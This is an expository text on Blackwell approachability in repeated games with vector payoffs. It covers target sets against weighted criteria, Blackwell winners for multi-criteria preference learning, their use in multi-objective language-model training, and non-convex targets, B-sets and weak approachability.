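The distance to a convex set is a convex function, so the average payoff's distance from the target is at most the average of the per-round distances. A player who keeps every round close to the target therefore keeps the average close too, but the average can also be close when individual rounds are far away, as the last row shows. The right measure depends on the problem. A yearly fuel budget applies to the total, so a week of low use can offset a week of high use. A limit on the daily dose of a medicine applies to each day separately.

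The same comparison works for any continuous convex cost $f$. The vectors with cost at most $c$ form a closed convex set, so the response condition gives the lowest cost that the player can guarantee for the average payoff in the long run:

$$\max_y \min_x f(g(x, y)).$$

Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2014), in *Approachability in Unknown Games*, give this formula for the case where $f$ is the distance to a target set. A player who commits to one mixed action and applies $f$ to the expected payoff can only guarantee

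$$\min_x \max_y f(g(x, y)),$$

which may be larger. In the matching game, the two numbers are 0 and 0.354. If $f$ is a weighted sum, the minimax theorem makes them equal, so a player with fixed weights gains nothing from being able to adapt. Adapting can improve the guarantee only if the criterion is curved. It also takes many rounds, so it cannot help with a single choice, such as the one for which *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) defines the Blackwell winner.

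### Missing equilibria

Researchers who study games with several objectives make the same distinction for utilities, which players want to be large. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, recommend averaging the utilities if the result of a single play matters, and taking the utility of the average payoff if the average over many plays matters. The two methods give the same result when the utility is a weighted sum of the objectives.

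*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a commuter who wants speed and comfort, and whose utility is the product of the two scores. One day's trip scores (0, 2) and the next day's scores (2, 0). Each trip has utility 0, so the average utility is 0. But the average payoff is (1, 1), which has utility 1.

If both sides average their utilities, the game becomes an ordinary game with scalar payoffs, and John Nash's theorem says that it has an equilibrium. If they apply their utilities to the expected payoff vector, there may be none. Rădulescu and colleagues prove this with a game that has three actions per side, and the smaller version they also give shows the same thing. Both sides receive the same vector:

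| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| **Bottom** | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |

Suppose the player, who picks the row, wants a balanced expected payoff and uses the product of its two coordinates as a utility. The opponent wants an unbalanced one and uses the sum of their squares. If the opponent plays Right with probability $q$, the player can play Top with probability $q$, which makes the expected payoff (2, 2) and gives the opponent a utility of 8. The opponent can raise this to at least 10 by always playing Left or always playing Right, whichever moves the payoff further from (2, 2). The player then wants to rebalance. So whatever the two sides do, one of them has a reason to change strategy.

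Although the game has no equilibrium in mixed actions that each side chooses once and for all, approachability still determines the long-run outcome. For every $q$, the player has a reply that gives (2, 2), so the point (2, 2) is approachable. Blackwell's strategy brings the average payoff there whatever the opponent does, which gives the player a utility of 4, the highest possible in this game. If both sides judge outcomes by the long-run average payoff, this strategy and any strategy of the opponent form an equilibrium of the repeated game, since the opponent gets 8 whatever it does.

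The problem comes from the opponent's utility, which is higher at the extremes than in between. Ropke and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if every side's utility is continuous and quasiconcave. A utility is quasiconcave if the payoff vectors that reach any given level of it form a convex set, and Blackwell's theorem for convex targets requires the same of the target set. The product of two nonnegative coordinates is quasiconcave, but the sum of their squares is not, because the vectors that reach a given level lie outside a disc.

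Ropke and colleagues also show that the two methods may share no equilibria, even when equilibria exist under both. But any equilibrium for the utility of the average in which neither side randomizes is also an equilibrium for the average utility. This is because the two methods give the same number for any single pair of actions, and mixing actions cannot raise an average utility above that of the best single action.

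### Comparing the criteria

Besides weights, there are several common ways to turn a vector into one number or to rank vectors:

- A worst-coordinate rule looks only at the largest loss. The player needs a common scale for the losses, but no weights beyond that.
- A lexicographic rule ranks the coordinates by importance. It makes the first loss as small as possible, and considers the second only to break ties.
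- An ideal-point rule takes the best value of each coordinate separately and tries to get as close as possible to the resulting vector, which is often unattainable.
- The Nash bargaining product starts from a disagreement point, the result if no compromise is reached. It multiplies the improvements over that point in each coordinate, and the player tries to make the product large.

The table shows what each rule guarantees for the average losses in the two-table game. The ideal point is (0, 0), and the disagreement point is (1, 1).

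| Criterion | What the player must supply | Long-run guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, one mixed action | Weights | Weighted loss at most 1/4, but either loss may reach 1/2 |
| Lexicographic | An order of importance | First loss 0, but the second may reach 1 |
| Worst coordinate | A common scale | Neither loss above 1/4 |
| Ideal point | The point and a way to measure distance | Distance at most 0.354 |
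| Nash product | A disagreement point | Product at least 9/16 |
| Target set | For example, limits 0.36 and 0.16 | Both losses within their limits |

Under the worst-coordinate, ideal-point and Nash-product rules, the guarantee applies to the average losses, and the player needs approachability to achieve it. In all three cases, the opponent's strongest mixed action is a fair coin, and so is the player's best reply, which gives expected losses of (1/4, 1/4). But the rules allow different averages. The ideal-point rule allows (0.35, 0), which the worst-coordinate rule forbids, and the Nash-product rule allows (0.43, 0), which both others forbid.

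A lexicographic player must refuse any increase in the first loss, however small, even in exchange for a much larger reduction in the second. To keep the first loss at exactly 0, the player has to accept a limit of 1 on the second. If the player instead lets the first loss average 0.01, the limit on the second falls to 0.81, because $\sqrt{0.01} + \sqrt{0.81} = 1$.

Changing units affects some of these rules but not others. If the player starts measuring fuel in milliliters, fuel will dominate a weighted sum, the worst coordinate and the distance to an ideal point, unless the player rescales to compensate. The lexicographic order doesn't change, and neither does the choice that maximizes the Nash product, since new units multiply every product by the same number. The player only has to restate separate limits in the new units.

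Another rule protects against the worst case in each coordinate separately. Hamel and Löhne find that it leads to very conservative strategies that often make little sense. In the two-table game, a player who always plays Left with probability $\ell$ has worst expected losses of $\ell$ in the first coordinate and $1 - \ell$ in the second. These add up to 1, but the opponent cannot cause both at once. With $\ell = 1/2$, the worst expected loss is 1/2 in each coordinate, while an adaptive player can keep the average loss in each coordinate to at most 1/4.

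Some practical problems specify which function of the total matters, and this is often not the Euclidean distance, as *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs* (2020) remarks. In *Improved algorithms for online load balancing*, Liu, Hatano and Takimoto (2020) study a player who divides each round's data among $K$ servers before knowing how fast they will be. The player wants to minimize the busiest server's total working time.

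Here too, summing the maxima gives a different result from taking the maximum of the sums. Suppose that in each round one of two servers needs an hour to process all the data and the other needs no time, and that they swap roles every round. If the player always splits the data evenly, the busier server works half an hour in each round. Over 100 rounds these maxima add up to 50 hours, but each server works only 25 hours in total.

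The player cannot guarantee a short total time, because all the servers may be slow. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the player with the best fixed split in hindsight. For example, if two servers need 1 and 3 hours for a full load, the best split gives three quarters of the load to the faster one, and both finish after 45 minutes. To turn this into an approachability problem, they record both the servers' actual working times and their speeds. The target set contains all pairs in which the longest working time is at most that of the best fixed split at those speeds. After $T$ rounds, the player's total then exceeds that of the best split by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{T \log K}$, so the excess per round goes to zero.

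A player can also choose new weights in each round to keep such a function of the total small. *Online Learning with Vector Costs and Bandits with Knapsacks* (2020) gives each action a scalar loss that reflects how much it would increase the size of the total cost vector. It uses a smoothed measure of size because looking only at the largest coordinate can be shortsighted. Starting from zero, a player who did that would choose an action with cost vector (0.99, 0.99) over one with (1, 0), using far more of the second resource to save a little of the first.

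### Who chooses the target

All of these rules, including a target set, need some input about what the player wants. Mannor and colleagues describe the target set as the admissible values of the different objectives. Sometimes a law or a budget sets these values, and sometimes they follow from the problem, as with the servers. Otherwise the player has to choose them.

One objection is that choosing a target set involves a hidden value judgment, just as choosing weights does. The two-table game supports this. Suppose a player chooses the limits (0.01, 0.81). Raising the first limit slightly would let the player lower the second by nine times as much. A player who turns this down is treating the first loss as at least nine times as important as the second. A player who chooses (1/4, 1/4) is treating the two losses as equally important.

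But these rates apply only to the choice between targets. Once the player has set the limits, reducing one loss cannot make up for exceeding the limit on the other, whereas a weighted sum allows any such exchange. Limits may also be easier to state. Rădulescu and colleagues note that people sometimes can't specify a utility function directly, so analysts ask them to score or rank possible outcomes and infer the function from their answers. Sorting outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones requires less, but people may still get it wrong, especially if they don't know what is attainable. The condition $\sqrt a + \sqrt b \ge 1$ helps here by showing how much the limit on one loss must rise when the limit on the other is lowered.

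A more serious objection is that approachability does not rank the points inside the target, so the result may be wasteful. Suppose both limits are 1/4 and the opponent always plays Top. The player could avoid all losses by always playing Right. But a player who follows Blackwell's strategy and chooses Left whenever the strategy allows it will have an average first loss of about 1/4. This result is not Pareto efficient, because the player could have reduced the first loss without increasing the second.

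The player can avoid this waste without giving up the guarantee by pursuing a second goal while the average is within the limits. For example, the player can play Right if the opponent has mostly played Top and Left if the opponent has mostly played Bottom. Against an opponent who always plays Top, the average losses then go to zero. Mannor and colleagues study a more systematic combination, in which the player keeps the average cost within a permitted set and, subject to that, brings the average payoff as close as possible to a desired one. But the player needs a second goal, because the target set alone gives no reason to prefer (0, 0) to (1/4, 0).

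Weights rank all payoff vectors, so they give the player a reason to prefer one over another. They are also simpler to use, because the player solves one linear program and can then repeat the same mixed action forever, without watching the opponent or remembering anything. The guarantee holds in expectation from the first round, so it doesn't depend on the game lasting long enough for the average to settle. Approachability has no advantage for a player who has a fixed exchange rate between the coordinates.

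For players without such a rate, a weighted sum may not express what they want. Ropke and colleagues describe an athlete who shares a small gym with a neighbor and wants to improve both fitness and strength. If the neighbor is running, the athlete gets (4, 1) from running and (1, 4) from lifting weights. The athlete judges a training schedule by the product of its average scores, so running half the time is best, with a utility of $2.5 \times 2.5 = 6.25$, compared with 4 for either exercise alone. No weighted sum makes this balanced schedule the only best choice, because equal weights give every mixture the same score, and with any other weights the athlete should always run or always lift.

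## Choosing between options judged on several criteria

The athlete can alternate between exercises and judge the average, but many choices come up only once. A carmaker may have to pick one driving program for all its cars, using only people's comparisons of two programs at a time. Kush Bhatia, Ashwin Pananjady and colleagues adapted Blackwell's target set to such choices in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*. Their rule, which selects a "Blackwell winner", extends an older rule for comparisons on a single criterion.

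### The von Neumann winner

Let $p(i, j)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers option $i$ to option $j$. Then $p(j, i) = 1 - p(i, j)$, and we set $p(i, i) = 1/2$. An option that beats every other would be the obvious choice, but there may not be one. Suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each with probability 0.75. Whichever option the player picks, there is another that most people prefer to it.

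Randomizing avoids this problem. A von Neumann winner is a mixed action that wins with probability at least 1/2 against every option. In the example, it picks each option with probability 1/3 and wins exactly half the time against any of them.

Such a winner always exists. The comparison is a scalar game in which the opponent picks the rival option. If the opponent commits to a mixed action first, the player can copy it and win half the time. By the minimax theorem, the player can do at least as well when committing first. Miroslav Dudík and colleagues use this winner in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), though voting theorists had studied it since the 1960s as the "maximal lottery". The paper also covers choices that depend on context, such as a description of a web user. It treats each rule for choosing as an option, so the same proof applies.

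### Several criteria

With several criteria, each comparison gives a vector payoff with one win probability per criterion. Bhatia and colleagues keep these probabilities separate because a mixture's overall win probability may not be the average of its options' win probabilities. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a comfortable driving program to a fast one. If overall win probabilities averaged, a half-and-half mixture would win 45 percent of its comparisons with the comfortable program. Yet most people might prefer the mixture to both programs because its comfort and speed are both tolerable. The method therefore assumes that probabilities average only within each criterion.

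The player chooses a convex target set $S$ of acceptable score vectors. If a vector is in $S$, so is every vector that is at least as large in each coordinate. For each mixed action $x$, the player finds the rival $y$ whose score vector $P(x, y)$ lies farthest from $S$. A Blackwell winner makes this worst distance as small as possible:

$$\min_x \max_y\, \mathrm{dist}\big(P(x, y), S\big).$$

The worst distance changes continuously with the probabilities in $x$, so at least one Blackwell winner always exists. With one criterion and a target set of values of at least 1/2, the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner. Weighted sums are also a special case, where the target set is a half-space.

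Suppose option A beats option B with probability 0.9 on comfort and 0.2 on speed. The table gives the scores for comfort and speed, in that order:

| Player's choice | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.2) |
| B | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| A with probability 4/7 | (0.329, 0.629) | (0.729, 0.329) |

With equal weights, A beats B by 0.55 to 0.45, so a player who uses the weighted sum always picks A and gets a speed score of 0.2 against B. If the player instead picks A with probability $x$, the lowest comfort score is $0.1 + 0.4x$, when the rival picks A, and the lowest speed score is $0.5 - 0.3x$, when the rival picks B. These two scores are equal, at about 0.329, when $x = 4/7$. A rival that mixes A and B cannot push either score lower, because mixing only averages the player's scores against A and against B.

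If the target is at least 0.32 on each criterion, every $x$ from 0.55 to 0.6 meets it, and all of these mixtures are Blackwell winners. If the target is at least 0.5 on each, no mixture meets it, and the only winner is $x = 4/7$, which misses the target by 0.171.

These scores are probabilities calculated before the draw. The player ends up with B with probability 3/7, and B wins only 10 percent of its comfort comparisons with A. The balance is real only if the player can keep redrawing or makes a separate draw for each of many people.

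### What is lost without repetition

If the comparisons were repeated, the player could approach the target of at least 1/2 on every criterion, however many options and criteria there were. The response condition holds because copying the opponent's mixed action gives exactly 1/2 on each criterion. Blackwell's strategy would weight each criterion by its current shortfall and play the von Neumann winner for the weighted comparison. In the example, the player would pick A whenever comfort made up more than 3/7 of the total shortfall and B whenever it made up less, and both shortfalls would go to zero.

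A player who chooses only once cannot react in this way, so the miss of 0.171 remains. The definition of a Blackwell winner uses a target set and the distance to it, as Blackwell's theory does, but there is no running average for the player to correct. Bhatia and colleagues call a target "achievable" only if the player can guarantee it in a single play.

In return, the calculation is easier. Testing whether a set is approachable is NP-hard in general, but the worst distance to a convex target is a convex function of $x$, which standard methods can minimize. When the target consists of a minimum $c_j$ for each criterion $j$, a single linear program is enough. The player makes $t$ as large as possible subject to

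$$\sum_i x(i)\, p_j(i, r) - c_j \ge t \quad \text{for every criterion } j \text{ and rival } r.$$

If the largest $t$ is negative, the player cannot meet the target, and the worst miss is $-t$. If it is positive, the player meets the target by a margin of $t$. For more general convex targets, Bhatia and colleagues give algorithms that repeatedly compute distances to the target or project onto it.

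### How many comparisons the player needs

In practice the player has to estimate the probabilities from surveys. The simplest method is to treat the observed frequencies as exact and find the Blackwell winner for them. If every score is off by at most 0.02, any mixture's worst miss is also off by at most 0.02. The chosen mixture may look up to 0.02 better than it is, and the best mixture up to 0.02 worse, so the chosen mixture's worst miss is at most 0.04 larger than the best mixture's.

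With $d$ options and $k$ criteria, this method needs on the order of $d^2 k/\varepsilon^2$ randomly chosen comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst miss. Doubling the number of options or halving the error therefore requires about four times as many comparisons. Bhatia and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the target is at least 1/2 on every criterion. Some problems need fewer comparisons. In a larger version of the rock-paper-scissors example, again with one criterion, the number grows with $d$ instead of $d^2$.

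### A study of driving programs

Bhatia and colleagues tested the rule on five simulated driving programs, including a cautious one and an opportunistic one that tried to get ahead of other cars. Fifty people compared all ten pairs, saying which program was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and which they would rather ride in. The cautious program was the von Neumann winner for the overall preference. It also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried, including the average of the weights participants reported.

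The researchers had fixed two target sets before collecting the data, and each gave a mixture of programs:

- R1 came from a target with a separate minimum for each criterion, between 0.2 and 0.4. It used all five programs, none of them more than 31 percent of the time.
- R2 came from a target that required at least 0.25 on each criterion and a total of at least 0.9 for low aggression and low collision risk. It used the opportunistic program 65 percent of the time and the cautious one 31 percent.

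The simulated car drew a new program every 18 time steps, so people saw the mixture itself during a ride. In a second survey of 41 people, 66 percent preferred R2 to the cautious program, but 71 percent preferred the cautious program to R1. The researchers report a p-value of 0.03 for the preference for R2. But their hypothesis would have been supported if people preferred either mixture to the cautious program, and correcting for these two comparisons doubles the p-value to about 0.06.

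The published scores also allow a check on the assumption that probabilities average within each criterion. The table compares the scores this assumption predicts against the cautious program, calculated from the first survey, with those people gave in the second:

| Criterion | R1 predicted | R1 observed | R2 predicted | R2 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
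| More predictable | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Quicker | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| More conservative | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Lower collision risk | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

With 41 answers, chance typically shifts a score by about 0.08, and several of these gaps are more than twice that. The two surveys had different participants, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, under the assumption, R2 should have lost to the cautious program on every criterion, but it won on four of the five. The study shows that people can prefer a mixture to the best single program, but it gives little support to the model that selected the mixture.

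The choice of target also mattered a lot. By the first survey's scores, always using the opportunistic program would have met R1's target too, so that target did little to narrow the choice. R2's target was only just achievable, so it narrowed the choice much more. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether choosing a good target can be automated.

### Target sets in the training of language models

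Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of answers. They fit a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then adjust the language model to earn high rewards. If people judge helpfulness, harmlessness and humor separately, each answer gets a vector of rewards. Developers usually still combine these into a weighted sum, as *Meta-Aligner* (2026) does.

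Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a target set instead. It contains the reward vectors $z$ with nonnegative coordinates that satisfy

$$\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \ge c, \qquad p \le 1.$$

Each $\alpha_i$ gives the importance of one objective, and $c$ is the level the user requires. With $p = 1$, the condition is that an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards reaches $c$. Lower values of $p$ make it harder for a high reward on one objective to make up for a low reward on another, and in the limit $p = -\infty$ every reward must reach $c$.

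The algorithm closely follows Blackwell's strategy, but each iteration finds the best model for the current weights instead of playing a safe mixed action, then adds that model's expected rewards to the average. The rewards include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The output is an equal mixture of the models from all the iterations. Xiong and Singh do not assume that the target can be reached. They use Blackwell's inequality for the squared distance to show that the mixture's distance from the target exceeds that of the best possible model by an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ iterations, plus an error from limited data.

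This does use approachability's method, although the problem has no opponent. The expected rewards depend only on the model, so the weights change because the search is moving toward the target. The version that Xiong and Singh tested averages the weights instead of the reward vectors. A single good set of weights can be enough here because there is no opponent to exploit it.

The experiments ran seven iterations on a model with 7 billion parameters. For harmlessness and helpfulness with $p = 0.5$, the new method ended between 0.015 and 0.229 from the target, depending on the importance weights. The better of two weighted-sum methods ended between 0.078 and 1.137 away. For harmlessness and humor, the new method was clearly closer in two of five cases and about level in the other three. When the goal was to raise the lower of the two rewards, the new method beat a method designed for that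 purpose on harmlessness and helpfulness, but did worse on harmlessness and humor, scoring 1.097 against 1.146.

Xiong and Singh also consider several groups of users, each with its own target, and steer toward the intersection of the targets. Their method came closer than a worst-case method in seven of ten comparisons.

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Blackwell winner. Another language model compares answers on each item of a checklist, and its preferences can be cyclic, so it may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The target is a win probability of at least $q$ on every item against every rival model. If $q$ is at least 1/2, a rival can always hold the win probabilities to 1/2 by copying the model, so the largest shortfall is $q$ minus the lowest win probability. For any such $q$, the best model is therefore the one whose lowest win probability is highest.

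Training a model against copies of itself works for a single criterion, but it does not carry over directly to several because the order of moves still matters. Zhang and colleagues penalize the rival for departing from a reference model. This gives a formula for the rival's best reply, so only one model needs training. They call the result a "Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner".

At 7 billion parameters, their model scored 49.2 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 42.5 for a method that weights the checklist items. Judging the items separately helped on this benchmark, since a variant in which the judge gave one overall verdict scored 44.2. It made almost no difference on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, where the variant scored 55.3 and the full method 55.4.

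Claims that approachability underlies the training of language models in general are much looser. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, calls the connection to widely used systems "structural", meaning that the problems have a similar form but developers do not build these systems as approachability algorithms. Blackwell's guarantee also requires exact or nearly exact safe actions, and training a neural network may not find them. Paxton describes the target in the research versions as the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-efficient results. This does not match Xiong and Singh's method, whose target contains everything at or above a chosen level. A frontier by itself is usually curved and therefore not convex.

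Other methods set minimum levels without using approachability. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) optimizes some objectives and treats minimum rewards on the others as constraints. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) requires secondary objectives only to pass a threshold. In its test of harmlessness, where rewards ranged from −36 to 0, about 90 percent of answers scoring above −12 were harmless, which left little to gain from higher rewards. These thresholds define a target set, but the methods have no opponent and do not use projection to steer an average payoff into the set.

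## Target sets that are not convex

A target set is not convex if it is a curved frontier, or if the player accepts either of two separate ranges of results but nothing in between. The tests for convex sets can give the wrong answer for such targets.

In the matching game, suppose the target consists of the lower half of the square's left edge and the upper half of its right edge. The player can reply to any $y$ with $x = 0$ if $y$ is at most 1/2 and $x = 1$ otherwise, so the response condition holds. The half-space condition holds too. Any half-space that contains the target also contains its convex hull, which is approachable because it touches both the bottom and the top edge.

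Yet the opponent can exclude this target. They can answer every $x$ with $y = 3/4 - x/2$, so by the convex theorem with the roles reversed, they can drive the average payoff to the segment from $(0, 3/4)$ to $(1, 1/4)$. Every point of that segment is more than 0.22 away from the target. Telgarsky gives a similar example in a different game.

### Blackwell's geometric condition

Blackwell's strategy uses only one half-space at a time, which suggests a condition that makes sense for any closed set $S$. The set is a B-set if, for every point $z$ outside it, there are a nearest point $\pi$ of $S$ and a mixed action $x$ of the player with

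$$(g(x, y) - \pi) \cdot (z - \pi) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The hyperplane through $\pi$ perpendicular to the segment from $\pi$ to $z$ (a line, if payoffs have two coordinates) has the average payoff $z$ on one side. The mixed action keeps the next expected payoff on the other side or on the hyperplane itself. If $S$ is convex, all of $S$ also lies there, so the half-space condition guarantees that such an action exists. A nonconvex $S$ may lie on both sides of the hyperplane.

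Every B-set is approachable. The proof for convex sets used convexity only to find the safe action, which the definition of a B-set provides. The rest of the proof is unchanged, including the bound of $K/\sqrt n$ on the expected distance. Katz showed that the B-set condition is enough even for a player who sees the opponent's actions but forgets their own.

The definition requires only one nearest point to be suitable, but in a B-set every nearest point is. Let $y$ be any nearest point to $z$, and let $z'$ be the midpoint between $z$ and $y$. Then $y$ is the only nearest point to $z'$, so it must be suitable there. Since the direction to $y$ is the same from $z'$ as from $z$, the action that is safe at $z'$ is also safe at $z$.

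The matching game has B-sets that are not convex. One is the curve $x = 1/2 + y(1-y)/2$, which runs from the middle of the bottom edge of the square to the middle of the top edge and bulges right to $x = 5/8$ at half height. If the point of the curve nearest to the current average is not an end of the curve, the hyperplane through it is the curve's tangent. Each tangent crosses the bottom and top edges of the square, possibly at a corner, so it has the left edge on one side and the right edge on the other. The player can put the payoff on the left edge with $x = 0$ or on the right edge with $x = 1$, and one of these edges is always on the opposite side of the tangent from the current average. The B-set condition also holds when the nearest point is an end of the curve.

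The player would fail if the bulge were larger, as with the curve $x = 1/2 + y(1-y)$. The opponent can play 0 until the average is close to the curve's lower end, $(1/2, 0)$, and then switch to 1. Even if the player responds with $x = 1$, the average moves toward $(1, 1)$, going right only half as fast as it goes up. At height 1/4, the average has only reached $x = 0.625$, while the curve is at about 0.69.

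The gently bulging curve contains no convex set larger than a point, and no single point is approachable in this game. Lehrer and Solan's theorem on bounded memory therefore implies that a player who remembers only a fixed number of rounds, however large, cannot get arbitrarily close to the curve.

### Approachable sets contain a B-set

A set can be approachable without being a B-set. In the matching game, any set that contains the vertical line $x = 1/2$ is approachable. Suppose the target consists of this line and the left edge of the square, with the part between heights 0.4 and 0.6 removed from the edge. The average $(0, 0.2)$ is in the target, but from there the opponent can play 1 until the average reaches height 0.5. A player who keeps choosing 0 ends up in the gap, and one who heads for the middle line has to cross the space between the two lines, which is outside the target. The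 opponent can wait as long as it likes before starting this run of 1s, so the player should ignore the left edge from the start.

In general, a closed set is approachable exactly when it contains a B-set, as Hou proved in 1971. Spinat (2002) rediscovered this in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Approachability*, which does not cite Hou. A player who knows a B-set inside the target can approach the target by using Blackwell's strategy for that B-set. Finding a B-set may be difficult, and Telgarsky sees no obvious way to approach the target without first ruling out the damaged parts.

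To prove that every approachable set contains a B-set, Spinat looks for a smallest possible target. Perchet's version of the argument uses a slightly weaker property than approachability. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$, the player must have a strategy, which may depend on $\varepsilon$, that eventually keeps the average within $\varepsilon$ of the set. We can assume that the target is bounded, since we can remove any part of it outside the convex hull of the payoffs.

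1. Take a sequence of ever smaller closed sets inside the target that all have this property. Their intersection has it too, because any neighborhood of the intersection contains one of the sets. Zorn's lemma, a standard tool of set theory, then gives a minimal set $E$, which has the property although no smaller closed part of it does.
2. Suppose $E$ is not a B-set. Then there is a point $z$ outside $E$, with a nearest point $e$ in $E$, for which the player has no safe action. By the minimax theorem, the opponent has a mixed action $y_0$ that puts the expected payoff strictly on $z$'s side of the hyperplane through $e$, whatever the player does.
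3. The ball around $z$ that just touches $e$ has no point of $E$ in its interior. If the average is at $e$ and the opponent keeps playing $y_0$, the average moves into this ball and gets at least some fixed distance $\delta$ away from $E$. The same happens from every point close enough to $e$.
4. A strategy that stays much closer to $E$ than $\delta$ must therefore keep the average out of a neighborhood of $e$ in late rounds, except with small probability. But then the average also stays close to the rest of $E$, without that neighborhood. This contradicts the minimality of $E$, so $E$ is a B-set.

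Telgarsky found that the published proof of one of Spinat's lemmas seems to be incomplete, and proved a stronger version by a different method. If a sequence of bounded, closed, approachable sets converges, its limit is also approachable.

The theorem also shows that the weaker property implies the stronger one. If a player has a separate strategy for each tolerance $\varepsilon$, then Blackwell's strategy for $E$ works for all of them, because it does not depend on $\varepsilon$. This is not obvious, since Perchet notes that playing the separate strategies one after another may fail if the target is not convex.

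Minimal approachable sets are always connected (in one piece). *Repeated Games and Qualitative Differential Games* (As Soulaimani, Quincampoix and Sorin, 2009) credits this result to Spinat as well. The gently bulging curve is an example of a minimal approachable set. The opponent can hold the height of the average at 0 or at 1, so any approachable part of the curve includes both ends, and the only connected part that includes both ends is the whole curve.

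### A set that neither side can secure

For convex targets, one side or the other can always succeed. Blackwell showed that this is not true in general with a game in which the player picks the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| **Bottom** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The first coordinate of the average payoff is the fraction of rounds in which the player chose Top. The second is the fraction in which the player chose Top and the opponent chose Right. The target consists of two vertical segments:

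- the left segment, with points $(1/2, y)$ for $y$ from 0 to 1/4
- the right segment, with points $(1, y)$ for $y$ from 1/4 to 1

For any $N$, the player can put the average exactly in the target at round $2N$. The player chooses Top in the first $N$ rounds and counts how often the opponent chooses Right. If the opponent chose Right in at most half of these rounds, the player chooses Bottom in the next $N$ rounds, and the average at round $2N$ is $(1/2, y)$ with $y$ at most 1/4. Otherwise, the player stays with Top, and the average is $(1, y)$ with $y$ above 1/4. Since $N$ can be arbitrarily large, the opponent cannot keep the average away from the target from some round on, so the target is not excludable.

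But the player cannot keep the average there. Suppose the opponent plays Right whenever the first coordinate of the average is below 3/4, and Left otherwise. If the average stayed within 0.1 of the target from some round on, it would eventually stay near just one of the segments, because they are 1/2 apart and the average moves very little in late rounds.

When the average is near the left segment, the opponent always plays Right. Every payoff is then $(0, 0)$ or $(1, 1)$, so the two coordinates of the average become almost equal. This forces the average away from the segment, where the first coordinate is at least 0.4 and the second is at most 0.35. When the average is near the right segment, the opponent always plays Left, and the second coordinate falls toward 0, although it is at least 0.15 on that segment. The average therefore leaves the neighborhood of the target again and again, so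 the target is not approachable.

For example, suppose the average is $(0.5, 0.2)$ after 200 rounds. If the player chooses Top in half of the next 400 rounds and the opponent always plays Right, the first coordinate stays at 0.5, but the second rises to 0.4 by round 600, which is 0.15 above the top of the left segment. The player can later return to the target by repeating the original plan with a much larger $N$, but the opponent can then push the average out again.

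The result about connected sets also implies that the target is not approachable. If it were, it would contain a connected approachable set, which would have to lie in one of the two segments. But the opponent can prevent the average payoff from approaching the left segment by always playing Right, and from approaching the right segment by always playing Left.

### When the player knows the length of the game

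The player's plan in this game works because the player is planning for a particular round. Suppose an inspector will check once, on a date announced in advance, whether a firm meets a standard on average. The firm's average then only has to meet the standard on that date.

Sorin (2008), in *Approachability Theory and Differential Games*, defines the corresponding property as follows. A set $S$ is weakly approachable if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is an $N$ such that for every length $n \ge N$ the player has a strategy with

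$$E[\mathrm{dist}(\bar g_n, S)] \le \varepsilon$$

against every strategy of the opponent. The strategy may depend on $n$, and only the average at the end counts. In ordinary approachability, one strategy has to work at all late rounds. A set is weakly excludable if, for some $\delta > 0$, the opponent can in the same sense bring the final average to the points at distance $\delta$ or more from $S$.

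Blackwell's two segments are weakly approachable. If the game lasts $2N$ rounds, the player can bring the average payoff exactly into the target, and if it lasts $2N + 1$, the extra round moves the average by less than $1/N$.

Blackwell conjectured that every set is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable, and Vieille proved this in *Weak Approachability*. His proof replaces the rounds with continuous time. The result is a differential game, in which the players' choices at each moment determine the speed and direction of a moving point. Soulaimani and colleagues describe the main stages of the proof.

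Vieille starts by letting both sides announce their mixed actions and receive the expected payoffs, which removes chance from the game. Next, he rescales time so that the whole game lasts from 0 to 1 and each of the $n$ rounds takes $1/n$. As $n$ grows, play looks more and more like a continuous motion

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = g(x(t), y(t)), \qquad z(0) = 0,$$

in which $z(t)$ is the payoff collected so far as a share of the whole game. The final position $z(1)$ is the average payoff. The player wants to minimize its distance from $S$ and the opponent wants to maximize it.

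This differential game has a value $V$ even if $S$ is not convex. During a very short interval, the point moves almost in a straight line, so only the distance it moves in some direction $w$ matters. The players are therefore playing a game with the scalar payoff $w \cdot g(x, y)$, and by the minimax theorem neither side gains by moving last. The order of moves then makes no difference in the limit, although it can make a large difference in a single round.

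The result for long repeated games follows from converting continuous-time strategies into round-by-round strategies, with small errors from the length of a round and from chance. If $V$ is zero, $S$ is weakly approachable. If $V$ is positive, the opponent can keep the final average at a distance close to $V$ from $S$ in every sufficiently long game.

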